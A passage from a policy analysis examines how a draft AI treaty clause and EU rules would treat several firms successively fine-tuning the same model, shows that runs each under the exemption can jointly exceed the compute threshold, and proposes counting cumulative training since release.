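| 3 | 9.8 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 10.4 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 11.0 | 8.6 |

If the firms build on one another's work, the clause covers the fourth and fifth versions. The fourth firm must declare its plan before it starts, while the first three firms have done nothing wrong. If every firm starts from the original, the clause covers none of the versions. If the records don't show which version a firm started from, the case is doubtful, and that firm should have to prove its starting point.

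The answer is different under European rules, because each firm adds only 7.5 per cent of the original training compute, far below the one-third threshold. If a firm can't find out or estimate the original figure, fallback thresholds apply, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The answer also changes if the laboratory hired the five firms, because training on behalf of the original provider counts as part of the same model, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains.

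The MIRI draft bans any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP on models that existed before the agreement, but it doesn't instruct inspectors to add successive runs together. Five successive runs of 9×10^22 FLOP would total 4.5×10^23, more than four times the limit, though no single run would exceed it. Inspectors would have to approve each run and could refuse.

The model clause has a similar gap. If each firm adds 4.5×10^23 FLOP, the clause correctly counts the fifth version at 1.025×10^25 FLOP, but no firm has to declare it, because paragraph 4 exempts anyone who adds no more than 5×10^23 FLOP.

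The last sentence of paragraph 4 should therefore exempt a developer only if all the training added since the model's public release, including the developer's own, totals no more than 5×10^23 FLOP. The second firm would then lose the exemption, and the fifth would have to declare before crossing the threshold. To protect students who adapt the latest version on a few chips, the treaty could still exempt anyone who adds less than 10^21 FLOP. It would take more than 500 such contributions in a row to add 5×10^23.
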